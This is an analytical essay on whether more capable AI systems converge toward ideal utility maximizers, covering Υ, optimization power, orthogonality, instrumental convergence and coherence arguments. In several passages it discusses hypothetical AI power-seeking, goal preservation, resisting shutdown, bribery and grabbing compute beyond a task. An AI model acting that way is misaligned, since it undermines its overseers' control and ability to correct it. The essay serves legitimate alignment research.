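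Counting only rewards makes sense because, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* explains, a measure that used each agent's own utility function would favor agents that are easy to satisfy. But the restriction matters for the convergence claim, because an ideal agent can have goals other than reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a generalized AIXI that maximizes any continuous utility function, roughly one whose value very late events can change only slightly. Some such agents would have a very low Υ, although each would be ideal by its own utility function. A low Υ is therefore evidence that a system is not maximizing reward, but the system may still be maximizing something else.

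### A different machine, a different ideal

Which player is ideal also depends on the weights. If E1 and E2 swap weights, so that E1 has 1/4 and E2 has 1/2, the R-first learner becomes the ideal player, with a score of 0.6875. The former ideal drops to 0.5, below the player who always chooses R, even though none of the players has changed. In the full measure, the choice of reference machine determines which policy counts as ideal.

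| Policy | Score with the original weights | Score after the swap | Expected reward in its worst environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| L first, repeat if it pays, else switch | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0 |
| R first, repeat if it pays, else switch | 0.5625 | 0.6875 | 0.5 |
| Always L | 0.5625 | 0.3125 | 0 |
| Flip a coin each round | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.5 |
| Always R | 0.3125 | 0.5625 | 0 |
| R first, switch if it pays, else repeat | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0 |

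Hibbard shows that the choice of machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on one environment. We pick any environment and build a machine that runs it when given the one-bit program "1", which gives that environment a weight of 1/2. Every other useful program must begin with a long string of zeros, which makes the combined weight of all other environments as small as we like. An agent's score is then half its reward in the chosen environment, plus a negligible remainder. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue scores near the top of the scale. Alexander and Hutter suggest that this sensitivity could be useful, since one could deliberately choose a machine to measure intelligence at chess.

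Leike and Hutter prove that the choice of machine can also make AIXI perform badly. For any computable policy, they construct a machine that gives great weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but ends all rewards forever the first time it departs from it. An AIXI that uses this machine will follow the policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so, and it never finds out that departing wouldn't end its rewards. It still updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule and plans by expected reward, but its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses a different machine. There is also a machine on which doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, which depends on the choice of machine.

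Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that a change of machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but neither they nor anyone they cite has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

Scoring agents by a weighted average is a choice. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that decision theorists also use other criteria, such as maximin, which chooses the option with the best worst case. Decision theory does not rank these criteria by intelligence. In the game, maximin favors the R-first learner, which earns at least 0.5 in every environment, over the top scorer on the original weights, which may earn nothing. Dominitz and Manski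 also see no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely, and that belief is the reason for preferring Legg and Hutter's weights.

### What the convergence claim still needs

People who measure capability by Υ and say that capable systems converge on the ideal could mean that these systems get closer to it in score, or that they get closer in behavior or structure. The claim about score is true by definition, so it adds little beyond a description of how the scale works. The claim about behavior or structure would be much more informative, but it doesn't follow from the definition, and the players in the game are counterexamples to any general version of it. Because "closer to AIXI" can mean either, it is easy to argue for one claim and then draw conclusions from the other.

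According to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give it. A system that scores within 0.01 of AIXI must do the same only if passing up power would put its score more than 0.01 below AIXI's. Perhaps it would, since power helps with many tasks, but that depends on which environments have the most weight and what earns rewards in them, so it needs separate evidence.

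None of this counts against Υ as a definition. Chen sets out Carnap's four criteria for judging definitions of this kind: similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Carnap's example is the word "fish", which once covered whales and seals. Zoologists replaced that concept with a narrower one, giving up some similarity because the new concept was more useful to science. Carnap counts a definition as fruitful if it helps people state many general laws or theorems, so a definition can be valuable without being a discovery.

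Υ is exact enough to prove theorems about, including the unwelcome ones about reference machines. Empirical laws about it are harder to find, partly because nobody can compute it. Chen adds that only the future can show how fruitful a definition is. A law connecting Υ with coherence would be strong support for the definition. Anyone proposing one would have to measure coherence without referring to Υ or AIXI, and explain why real systems are not like the reward avoider, which is perfectly coherent and has the lowest score in the game.

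## Other definitions that contain a maximizer

Υ gives the reward avoider the lowest score in the two-round game, even though that player pursues its own goal perfectly. Other definitions of intelligence and rational agency allow for agents that want something other than reward. But they still refer to an ideal agent, sometimes only through the meaning of one term, so each settles part of the convergence claim by definition.

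### Optimization power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed scoring an agent by how small a target it hits. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) he ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, counts those that are at least as good as the one the agent reached, and divides by the total number. The negative logarithm turns this share into bits:

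optimization power of x = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as x / all outcomes).

An outcome in the top 1/1,024 scores 10 bits, and each additional bit halves that fraction. Ten light switches, for example, have 1,024 possible settings. If someone wants as many lights on as possible, getting all ten on scores 10 bits, because it is the single best setting. Nine lights score about 6.5 bits, because 11 settings are at least that good. Five lights score only 0.7 bits, because 638 settings are at least that good.

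The count assumes that all settings are equally likely if nobody interferes. If each switch has a 90% chance of being on anyway, all ten are on 35% of the time, and the same result scores 1.5 bits. So the measure needs baseline probabilities as well as a preference order. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several measures of this kind, also starts from these two.

The reward avoider does better on Yudkowsky's measure than on Υ. Yudkowsky notes that if we know an agent's utility function, we can also score its plan by how few plans have an expected utility at least as high. If we leave out coin flips, the two-round game allows eight plans, because there are two opening moves, each with two possible replies to a reward and two to no reward. Ranked by expected reward, the ideal player's plan is the best of the eight and scores 3 bits, while the reward avoider's is the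 worst and scores 0. But if we rank the plans by the reward avoider's own preferences, the order reverses and the reward avoider gets the 3 bits.

For a given set of outcomes, an agent with more optimization power has by definition reached an outcome higher in its own ranking. This is closeness in score again, with the agent's own preferences in place of reward. The measure also assumes that the agent has a ranking. The player who keeps paying to change seats has none, so we cannot count the outcomes that are "at least as good". We therefore cannot use the measure to show that strong optimizers have consistent preferences, because it applies only to systems we have already assumed to have them.

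If we infer the preference order from the outcome, every system gets the maximum score. Any setting of the switches scores 10 bits for an agent that wanted exactly that setting. Yudkowsky raises the same problem with a coin tossed 30 times, asking how we know that no mind wanted the resulting string. He answers that a supposed goal must explain more bits of observation than it takes to specify. Naming one setting out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so the theory that somebody wanted tonight's setting uses as many bits as it explains. But suppose a child flips the switches at random every evening, and every morning for 30 days the same setting is back. The same 10 bits of theory then account for 300 bits of observation.

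Yudkowsky also requires that there be no better description of the system that leaves out goals. We don't need to suppose that a coin that always lands heads wants to do so. Describing a system in terms of goals is justified when we can disturb it so that its next steps become hard to predict, but can still predict where it will end up. These conditions make "this system is an optimizer" a substantive claim, because the predictions may fail.

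However, a high score is weaker evidence of an optimizer than it looks. One commenter pointed out that if we knew any optimizer present would score at least 100 bits, a score of 10 bits would be evidence against an optimizer, even though a score that high occurs by chance only once in 1,024 times.

The number of bits also does not depend on how the agent got its result. A person who tries switch settings for hours scores the same as one who finds the right setting at once. Another commenter complained that the formula does not account for the number of trials, and a third objected that wealth and power also allow people to reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with bits in a single domain, and the post defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". That definition does not specify whether the optimizer contains explicit goals and plans.

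### Skill at finding means

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence by an ability instead of a result, using the word for something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The implied ideal is a planner that always finds the best means to its ends, whatever they are. A more intelligent agent is then, by definition, better at working out how to get what it wants.

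Bostrom's definition does not depend on what the agent wants. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may not have enough memory for complex motives, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which agents are logically possible, and Bostrom does not suggest that they would all be equally easy to build. He also thinks the thesis could hold for systems so alien that nothing in them clearly corresponds to beliefs or desires, so his definition does not imply that an intelligent system is close in structure to an ideal agent.

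It also does not imply coherence over time. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. Bostrom says this man's instrumental rationality could be impeccable. But on Monday the man would pay a cent to exchange a pinprick on Wednesday for an operation without anesthetic on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he would pay nearly anything to cancel the operation. Each choice serves his preferences at the time, but together they waste his money, and anyone who knows about his indifference can profit from it.

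Being skilled at planning is also different from always acting on the best plan. Bostrom remarks in a parenthesis that an agent could be superintelligent without having full instrumental rationality in every domain. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI is likely to be uneven in this way, with superhuman ability in some domains, below-human ability in others, and both deep insight and errors that few people would make within a single domain. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and argues that this ability can't be reduced to a single scale without arbitrary choices. If that is right, calling one such system "more intelligent" than another, or "closer to the ideal planner", often has no definite meaning.

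Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Staying in existence is one example, since an agent that still exists can usually do more for its goal. The thesis combines three claims. The first is that some things are useful for most goals, which is a claim about the world. The second is that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize their usefulness, which nearly follows from the definition. The third is that the agent will act on that recognition, which is a further step. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in separating the claim that power is useful for most goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will pursue it.

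One of Bostrom's intermediate aims is keeping one's present goals. An agent that still has its goal tomorrow is more likely to work for it then, which gives the agent a reason to prevent changes to the goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes this on Bostrom's own terms. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take a necessary means to any goal it has, because it no longer has the abandoned one. A defender of Bostrom might answer that the agent can foresee the loss and judge it by the goal it still has. Defining intelligence as "skill at means-ends reasoning" does not settle who is right, so this part of the thesis is substantive.

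According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) also uses three different conceptions of intelligence: the ability to do most of the cognitive tasks that humans can do, a quantity along a single dimension of general cognitive effectiveness, and skill in means-ends reasoning. The differences matter for the convergence claim because most evidence of progress in AI is about tasks. To get from "machines will do more of what people can do" to "machines will become better at pursuing goals of their own", we need an argument that success at tasks brings skill in means-ends reasoning with it, and using the word "intelligence" for both hides the need for that argument.

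### Success at instrumental goals

*Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, an August 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, turns the thesis of instrumental convergence into a definition: "An agent is intelligent to the extent it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals." The author proposes this because Υ gives no credit for being effective at anything except earning reward, which the author compares to calling a paperclip maximizer stupid because it makes so few staples. But a paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer would both need energy, and both might try to harness the nuclear energy of stars. If we score them on what both need, we can compare them without choosing between paperclips and staples. The words "tends to" allow for bad luck, much as the average over environments does in Υ.

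To apply the definition, we have to know which goals are convergent. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* suggests taking many goals that have short descriptions, finding the best policy for each, and checking whether most of these policies share some feature. If the best policies for making paperclips, making diamonds, keeping one button pressed and building a happy civilization all involve moving matter and energy efficiently, then doing so is a convergent strategy. The definition contains a maximizer because it measures an agent's intelligence by how far it succeeds at what ideal agents with other goals would be trying to do. The post acknowledges that the definition may depend on von Neumann and Morgenstern's conception of an agent, and offers it only as a rough start.

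On this definition, highly intelligent agents acquire energy, resources and influence to the extent that these are convergent goals, and no possible system could be a counterexample. Suppose somebody builds a machine that proves hard theorems on request using the computer it was given, and never tries to get another. The machine isn't very intelligent on the 2025 definition, but on Bostrom's it might be a brilliant planner that doesn't seek power, which would be evidence against the claim that such planners do.

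An agent's score under this definition can differ greatly from its skill. For example, a house has one open room and three locked ones, and a key by the front door opens all three. A robot's goal is to get an object from one of the four rooms. For three of the four possible goals, the best plan begins with taking the key, so taking the key is a convergent instrumental goal. If the object is in the open room, the robot should go straight past the key, but it gets no credit for this perfect plan. Another robot that collects every key it passes and then stands still forever gets full credit, although it achieves nothing else and may have no goal.

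The definition therefore replaces one fixed standard with another. The author notes that some goals make an agent unintelligent by this standard, such as dying as fast as possible. Very impatient agents also score badly because they don't stop to gather energy. Goals can also raise the score. Among agents that wrongly believe in Newtonian physics, some might happen to want arrangements of matter that are, unknown to them, working quantum computers. These agents would count as especially intelligent because they would keep building a powerful tool by accident.

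One commenter objected that the proposal turns what should be a theorem into a definition. The commenter argued that gathering resources only makes sense over many turns, whereas an agent can show intelligence in a single-turn game. The author granted that answering a mathematics question might take only one turn, but replied that the important cases, such as inventing new technology, take many. The reply gives a reason to care about the measure, but the commenter's point about the convergence claim still holds, because we need a definition of skill that leaves resources out to find out whether skilled agents seek them.

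Even so, which goals are convergent is still an open question about the world, and the answer could be surprising. Two agents with the same score can fill the world with quite different objects. A high score also doesn't show whether an agent has a final goal at all. The author suggests first comparing how equally intelligent agents behave, then asking whether something like a final goal accounts for the differences. A mouse brain, for example, might contain learned estimates of how good various situations are, but no explicit utility function.

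### When every policy is ideal

A more generous approach is to let an agent maximize any utility function whatever. AI Impacts' observation that some utility function fits any history of behavior has an exact form, which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any policy, and for every history h and action a define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

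The policy earns 1 at every step. Any policy that departs from it earns 0 whenever it does so. The original policy therefore maximizes U perfectly. (If an action could prolong the game, we must also set the utility to 0 at every step after the first departure, or the agent might gain by departing early and collecting points for longer.)

Shah applies this to a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with A, and an agent that follows a table filled in at random. All three are expected utility maximizers. Nobody can exploit them either, and it is unclear what exploiting a twitching robot would mean.

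Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not rule these agents out. Most of its conditions concern gambles, and if we know exactly which history each action leads to, there are no gambles to observe. The only condition left is the ban on circular preferences, which no policy can violate if the preferences are over whole histories.

Unlike Υ, a definition that allows any utility function leaves no room for a system to get closer to the ideal, because every system already maximizes some utility function perfectly. The twitching robot, for example, has zero regret under its own U when it is built and after every upgrade. It is then true that capable systems are utility maximizers, but this is also true of broken thermostats, so it doesn't help us predict how either will behave.

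Shah argues that a twitching robot could be intelligent, because it might contain a superb model of the world that never affects what it does. If we insist that an intelligent system must also use its knowledge to pursue goals, we have put goals into the definition of intelligence, and Shah would then ask whether people need to build systems that are intelligent in that sense. He fully agrees that nobody would build the robot, but that is a fact about the people who build machines, and a convergence claim needs facts of that kind to support it.

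### What two shopping trips can rule out

The obvious fix is to limit what utility can depend on. Shah considers utility functions that depend only on the state of the world at a given time, not on the actions that led to it. This limit alone rules out very little. A robot that twitches in place barely changes the world, so its behavior is optimal if its utility function ranks the current state highest. The limit becomes useful when we can observe several choices and assume that the same preferences explain all of them.

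Economists do this when they study revealed preference, an approach Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. They observe what people buy at various prices and ask whether any utility function could account for the purchases.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 1 pear | $9 | $6 |
| Tuesday | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 4 pears | $9 | $6 |

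On Monday the shopper could have bought Tuesday's basket for $6 and spent the other $3 on three more pears. If more fruit is always better, Monday's basket must have a higher utility than Tuesday's. On Tuesday the shopper could have bought Monday's basket and three more apples, so Tuesday's basket must have a higher utility than Monday's. No utility function can satisfy both conditions.

The contradiction requires three assumptions: utility depends only on the fruit in the basket, more fruit is better, and the utility function is the same on both days. If we drop any one of them, a utility function fits the shopper's choices. The shopper may enjoy buying whatever is expensive, may not care how much fruit there is, or may like pears better on Tuesdays. Shah's construction drops such assumptions, since a history includes the day, the prices and everything else, and no history occurs twice.

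A shopper who instead buys the basket with more of the cheaper fruit each day passes the test. But a test of coherence is informative only if an incoherent system would have a fair chance of failing it. For example, if prices stay the same and only the budget changes, a shopper who spends the whole budget cannot contradict themselves in two trips, even if they choose the fruit by rolling dice.

Any limit may also exclude sensible preferences. Shah points out that utility over snapshots of the world can't capture everything we care about. A voter may care whether an election was fair as well as who holds office afterward, and two worlds can look alike now even if only one had a fair election. He also sees no reason to assume that an AI system will have utility over snapshots. Whether training produces preferences of this kind is an empirical question.

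### Simple goals and simple mechanisms

Another repair is to allow only simple utility functions. Shah's U is usually as complicated as the policy it comes from. For example, a random table that gives a yes or a no after every possible run of up to nine yes-or-no signals has 1,023 entries, and its U has to contain all of them. By contrast, "earn as much as possible" is a short description that can explain much behavior. Shah expects an agent that explicitly represents its utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because a system can only represent a function that is fairly simple.

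Requiring a simple utility function is not enough to exclude the twitching robot, because "one point for every twitch" is about as simple as a utility function can be. The problem seems to be that this description adds nothing to "the robot twitches". Yudkowsky raises the same objection to saying that a coin wants to land heads. We need to compare the best description that uses goals with the best one that doesn't.

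Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make this comparison with Bayes's rule. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing by its physical workings and explaining it by beliefs and desires. A device, in their terms, is a system that we describe by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent is one that we describe by the function it optimizes. Starting from even odds, the probability that a system is an agent is

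P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability of the observed behavior averaged over all the agents under consideration, and M_d is the same average over devices.

Their test used a triangle that moves through a grid of corridors with four colored balloons. Each possible agent has one balloon as its goal and takes a shortest route to it, apart from occasional mistakes. Each possible device reacts only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. These two inputs can combine in 24 ways, and the device has four possible moves for each, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules even without mistakes. The experimenters steered the triangle along various paths and calculated the probabilities.

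| Path of the triangle | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | below 0.001% |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | below 0.001% |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 8% |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 99.9% |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 99.999% |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | above 99.999% |

Shah's construction guarantees that some utility function rewards the circling triangle for circling. The triangle is still classified as a device here because a short rule predicts its path far better than any of the four goals. The wall follower is more instructive because an observer might well say that it wants to avoid walls. Orseau and colleagues remark that this impression fades once we see that a simple reactive rule explains its path.

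These probabilities depend on the hypotheses the observer considers. For the path that changes direction halfway, the researchers allowed agents to switch goals from time to time. If agents had to keep one goal throughout, the device description would have been much more probable than the agent description. The list of four goals also matters, since an agent that wanted to circle would have fared differently if the list had included circling.

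The observer's computing power also matters. An observer with unlimited computation could describe an agent as a device whose rule contains a complete planning program. The agent description could then be shorter than the device description by at most the length of that program, however long the behavior went on. To limit this effect, the researchers suggest that observers also count a description's running time. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to attribute goals to humans, because it could model our brains directly.

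A system can be an agent in this sense without being built to represent goals or compare plans. Dennett's thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "heat when it is too cold" and the goal description "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that can play well without looking ahead, by reacting only to the current position. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal of what it does. The network therefore fits a description in terms of goals, but this does not show that it represents a goal or compares plans.

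*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also starts from Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps predict what it does, and develops a formal measure of how goal-directed a system is. Under such measures, the claim that capable systems become more like maximizers can be false. The triangle that wandered to the blue balloon took almost twice as many steps as it needed, but the evidence that it was an agent was about a hundred times stronger than for the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon. This was partly because the longer path gave observers more evidence. A machine could also be excellent at its work and still be classified as a device, if a short rule accounts for everything it does.

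## The argument from capability to coherence, premise by premise

A machine can be excellent at its work and still fit the description of a device, so we can't take it for granted that capable systems will be maximizers. People who expect convergence need an argument for it, and the usual one has three premises:

1. Developers will build more and more capable systems.
2. More capable systems are closer to ideal agents.
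3. What is true of ideal agents is roughly true of systems close to them.

If all three premises hold, the theory of ideal agents will describe future systems, and researchers can learn how those systems will behave by proving theorems today. People rarely write out the full argument. For example, gsastry attributed to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute the intuition that advanced agents will act more like ideal agents because they are advanced. That intuition is little more than the second premise.

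### "Capable" in two premises

The evidence for the first premise is about how well systems perform tasks, not how close they are to an ideal agent. Developers compare systems by how many programming problems they solve or how accurately they translate, and customers pay for such work. Past progress makes the premise likely, though governments could still make it false by halting development.

The second premise is certain only if "more capable" means "nearer to the ideal", as it does when we measure capability by Υ. An argument equivocates if a word changes meaning partway through. A textbook example is "Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark." Each premise is true on one meaning of "light", but no single meaning makes both true. We can check the convergence argument for equivocation by using one meaning of "capable" at a time.

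| | If "capable" means good at tasks | If "capable" means near the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will build more capable systems | Likely, given past progress | Needs evidence that progress on tasks brings systems nearer to the ideal |
| More capable systems are closer to ideal agents | Needs the same evidence | True by definition |

Whichever meaning of "intelligence" we choose, someone still has to show that getting better at tasks brings a system closer to the ideal agent. The choice only determines which premise depends on that claim.

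Suppose a translation program improves from 90 correct sentences in 100 to 97. Its regret falls from 10 to 3, so its score is closer to a perfect translator's. But if we ask it to compare three translations, two at a time, it may prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first as often as it did before. We can't tell from the count of correct sentences, because it doesn't cover such choices.

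The third premise also depends on whether closeness means making similar choices or getting similar scores. A theorem about AIXI's choices applies to systems that choose as AIXI does, but a policy can score within 0.01 of AIXI while ignoring everything after the ninetieth step. How close a system must be therefore varies from one theorem to another.

The argument can still work if we use the task meaning throughout and read the second premise as a causal claim. Either the process of making systems better at tasks or their skill at those tasks would then have to make them more like ideal agents.

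### Two senses of intelligence in the argument for existential risk

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) find a similar fault in a better-known argument, the standard case that AI threatens human survival. They reconstruct it as resting on two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises, but only because they read "intelligence" differently in each.

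The premise about superintelligence can be read as referring to general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis can be read as referring to instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. On these readings, the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, so they don't combine into a valid argument.

Using one sense of "intelligence" throughout makes the argument valid, but Müller and Cannon think it makes one of the premises doubtful. If the sense is general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis needs new support. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, and even someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide to stop. We should expect a machine with far greater general intelligence than ours to be able to do this too. A machine with only instrumental intelligence may not be dangerous enough for the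 argument. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but it threatens nobody because it has no information about the world beyond the board.

To become a threat, a Go program would have to consider matters outside the game, as an adult does when letting a child win so that both enjoy themselves. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, called AlphaGo+++, and list thoughts it must have or lack for the standard argument to hold. It must be able to realize that it can't win after someone has turned it off, and that bribing its opponent would work. But it must never realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

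The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in 2021 that the standard argument still holds, because a machine can think about its goal and still keep it. AlphaGo+++ might know that people consider some things more important than Go. To give up winning, it would need a standard by which winning is a bad goal. If its only standard is whether a change helps it win, it will keep that goal. On his view, instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

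Müller and Cannon had considered two ways to defend the argument along these lines. One is to assume that no goal is better than any other, so reflection could not discover a better one. The other is to suppose that a machine could recognize that its goal is bad yet have no motivation to change it. They answer that each assumption needs its own defense. The remaining dispute is over whether insight into goals must move an intelligent agent to act, which is a substantive question about minds.

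Häggström's repair also leaves the other premise in need of support, because someone must still show that developers will build machines whose skill at finding means extends to banks, power supplies and people. A commenter under Shah's post on coherence arguments described how a program might affect the world outside its game. A chess program fills the computer's memory with possible moves. The operating system shuts down other programs to free memory, which lets the chess program examine more positions and win more games. Training would therefore reinforce filling the memory, although the program has no concept of an operating system. The example is hypothetical and very far from a loss of human control, but it shows that a system can act outside its task without reflecting on its goals.

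The convergence argument needs a repair like Häggström's, which uses "intelligence" in one sense throughout and argues for the premise that is then no longer certain. Yudkowsky had already tried to argue for the second premise.

### The taxi passenger

In the Arbital article on optimized agents, Yudkowsky describes someone who prefers being in San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and who will pay $50 for a taxi to a city they prefer. After three rides they are back in Berkeley with $150 less, and they might start the same trip again. Economists call this a money pump. We can call the result a loss because the passenger consistently prefers more money to less, whatever their preferences about cities.

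A less obvious example uses two ten-sided dice that give a number from 00 to 99. Most people would rather have $1 million for certain than $5 million if the dice show 10 or more. But most people also prefer $5 million on 91 to 99 to $1 million on 90 to 99. Suppose one person makes both choices, and set the utility of winning nothing at zero. The first choice then implies

u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million),

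and the second implies

0.09 × u($5 million) > 0.1 × u($1 million).

If we multiply the second line by ten, it contradicts the first, so no utility function fits both choices.

Yudkowsky shows how this inconsistency can also lose the player money. A switch determines which of the two long shots the player holds, and it starts at the $1 million gamble. The player pays a cent to move it to the $5 million gamble. The first die then shows the tens digit. If it isn't a 9, the player wins nothing with either gamble and has wasted a cent. If it is a 9, the $1 million gamble has become a certain $1 million and the other has become a 90% chance of $5 million, so the player pays another cent to move the switch back. In both cases, the player would have done better to leave the switch alone.

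Yudkowsky's argument uses these losses to explain what could make a system more coherent. A passenger who notices the missing $150 may change their behavior, and programmers who see their AI riding in circles will try to stop it. If a system learns from rewards, training will tend to reinforce less wasteful behavior, and natural selection can do the same for organisms. In each case, the loss is enough to create pressure for change, even if nobody recognizes the behavior as irrational.

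Yudkowsky then divides the second premise into two claims, that sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent to humans and that relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized. This separates how a system is produced from whether it is coherent, so evidence about the process could show that the argument doesn't apply.

The first claim is nearly true by definition, however, because the article describes the optimization in question as the kind that reliably removes such waste. It is unclear whether real training does this. A system may well become an excellent translator without ever being offered a taxi ride in training. If it has circular preferences among cities, they would then never lower its performance in training, so training would not select against them.

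Yudkowsky recognizes this loophole. A process might produce a highly advanced agent yet overlook some particular form of incoherence, although he adds that the agent must then also tolerate it, or it would change itself. Another loophole is harmless incoherence. For example, an agent may think a theorem is unlikely to be true. When it is then asked about the theorem together with a helpful lemma, it sees how a proof could go and gives the pair a higher probability than it gave the theorem alone. Two statements can't be more probable together than either is alone, but nobody could make this agent lose anything by pointing that out.

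Yudkowsky's exception to the second claim is a system that could be powerful but predictably incoherent because it runs fixed algorithms on enormous computing power. Its builders would have to prevent it from improving itself or creating other agents, since either could bring back the missing optimization. Yudkowsky thinks such a system would be difficult to build, but he takes the possibility seriously and advises against safety methods that depend on advanced agents being coherent, unless those methods include further safeguards.

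### A consistent agent without a utility function

Yudkowsky also claims that a family of theorems shows that any agent without consistent probabilities and utilities will behave self-destructively. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examines the theorems people usually cite and finds that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, does not show that an agent whose preferences violate one of its conditions will ever pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another available strategy.

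The condition in dispute is completeness, which requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or to value them exactly equally. Suppose someone has no preference between a job in Oslo and the same job in Lisbon. If they valued the jobs equally, a $500 bonus for Lisbon would make them prefer Lisbon. But if the choice is hard, they may still have no preference between Oslo and Lisbon with the bonus, even though they prefer Lisbon with the bonus to Lisbon without it. No single set of utilities can represent these preferences, because Oslo would need the same utility as Lisbon with the bonus and as Lisbon without it, and those two utilities differ.

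This person can avoid losing money by refusing any option that is worse than one they have already turned down. Without that rule, they could swap the Lisbon offer with the $500 bonus for Oslo, because they have no preference between the two, then swap Oslo for Lisbon without the bonus, and end up $500 poorer. With the rule, they can still make the first swap, but they refuse the second because they have already given up a better Lisbon offer. They still have no preference between the cities, and the dealer gets nothing.

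Despite this objection, circular preferences like the taxi passenger's are still costly for anyone who also wants money. But optimization could remove every money pump and still leave an agent like the job seeker, who follows a sensible rule without ranking every pair of options.

Thornley is interested in such agents because they might let people shut them down. He points to a theorem implying that useful agents with complete preferences will often care whether someone presses their shutdown button, and so may try to prevent or cause the press. Researchers looking for an agent that lets people shut it down had assumed it must have complete preferences, partly because of the coherence arguments. If gaps in an agent's preferences are not self-destructive, designers could try to give it one about whether the button is pressed.

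### Pressure on the preferences an agent has

Shah's construction finds a utility function for any behavior, which seems to make coherence useless for prediction. Katja Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the pressure toward coherence acts on the preferences an agent actually has and changes what the agent does.

The taxi passenger could become coherent in several ways. They could stop preferring one of the cities to another, settle down and keep their money. They could also come to love taxi rides so much that each one was worth $50, and then their behavior wouldn't change. But someone who is upset about losing $150 has a reason to stop traveling, not to start loving taxis. We can therefore predict how the passenger will change if we know what they care about now.

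The predicted change is also toward the behavior that worries safety researchers. Grace's article for AI Impacts describes Shah's sense of "goal-directed" as roughly behavior that looks goal-directed to us, such as acting similarly across situations and accumulating resources. A passenger who stops paying for circular rides does a little more of both. Elsewhere, AI Impacts grants that coherence does not logically require this behavior but argues that systems will probably show more of it as they become more coherent.

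Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in a comment on Grace's post that we still have to infer an agent's preferences from its behavior. If we know only that the passenger keeps riding in circles, we can't tell whether they are wasting money or enjoying the trip. Grace's argument therefore requires independent evidence of what an agent wants. We can ask people what they want, or watch them for regret. For a machine learning system, we might use the training reward, which at least defines what counts as a loss during training, but the system may not want what the reward measures.

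Grace describes a real cause, but it could have little effect. If each ride cost a hundredth of a cent, the passenger might never bother to sort out their preferences.

### Whether the system cares about outcomes

In 2026, eight years after Shah published *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Yudkowsky commented that the essay had missed how the argument works. He imagined a trader who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and who loses a cent on each of three swaps. Under Shah's construction, the trader could have a preference for exactly that history of trades. But in almost any environment where reward depends on later outcomes, an AI trained by reinforcement learning will score worse if it goes around in circles. Training, Yudkowsky wrote, would eliminate such preferences over histories, and natural selection similarly explains why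 animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires.

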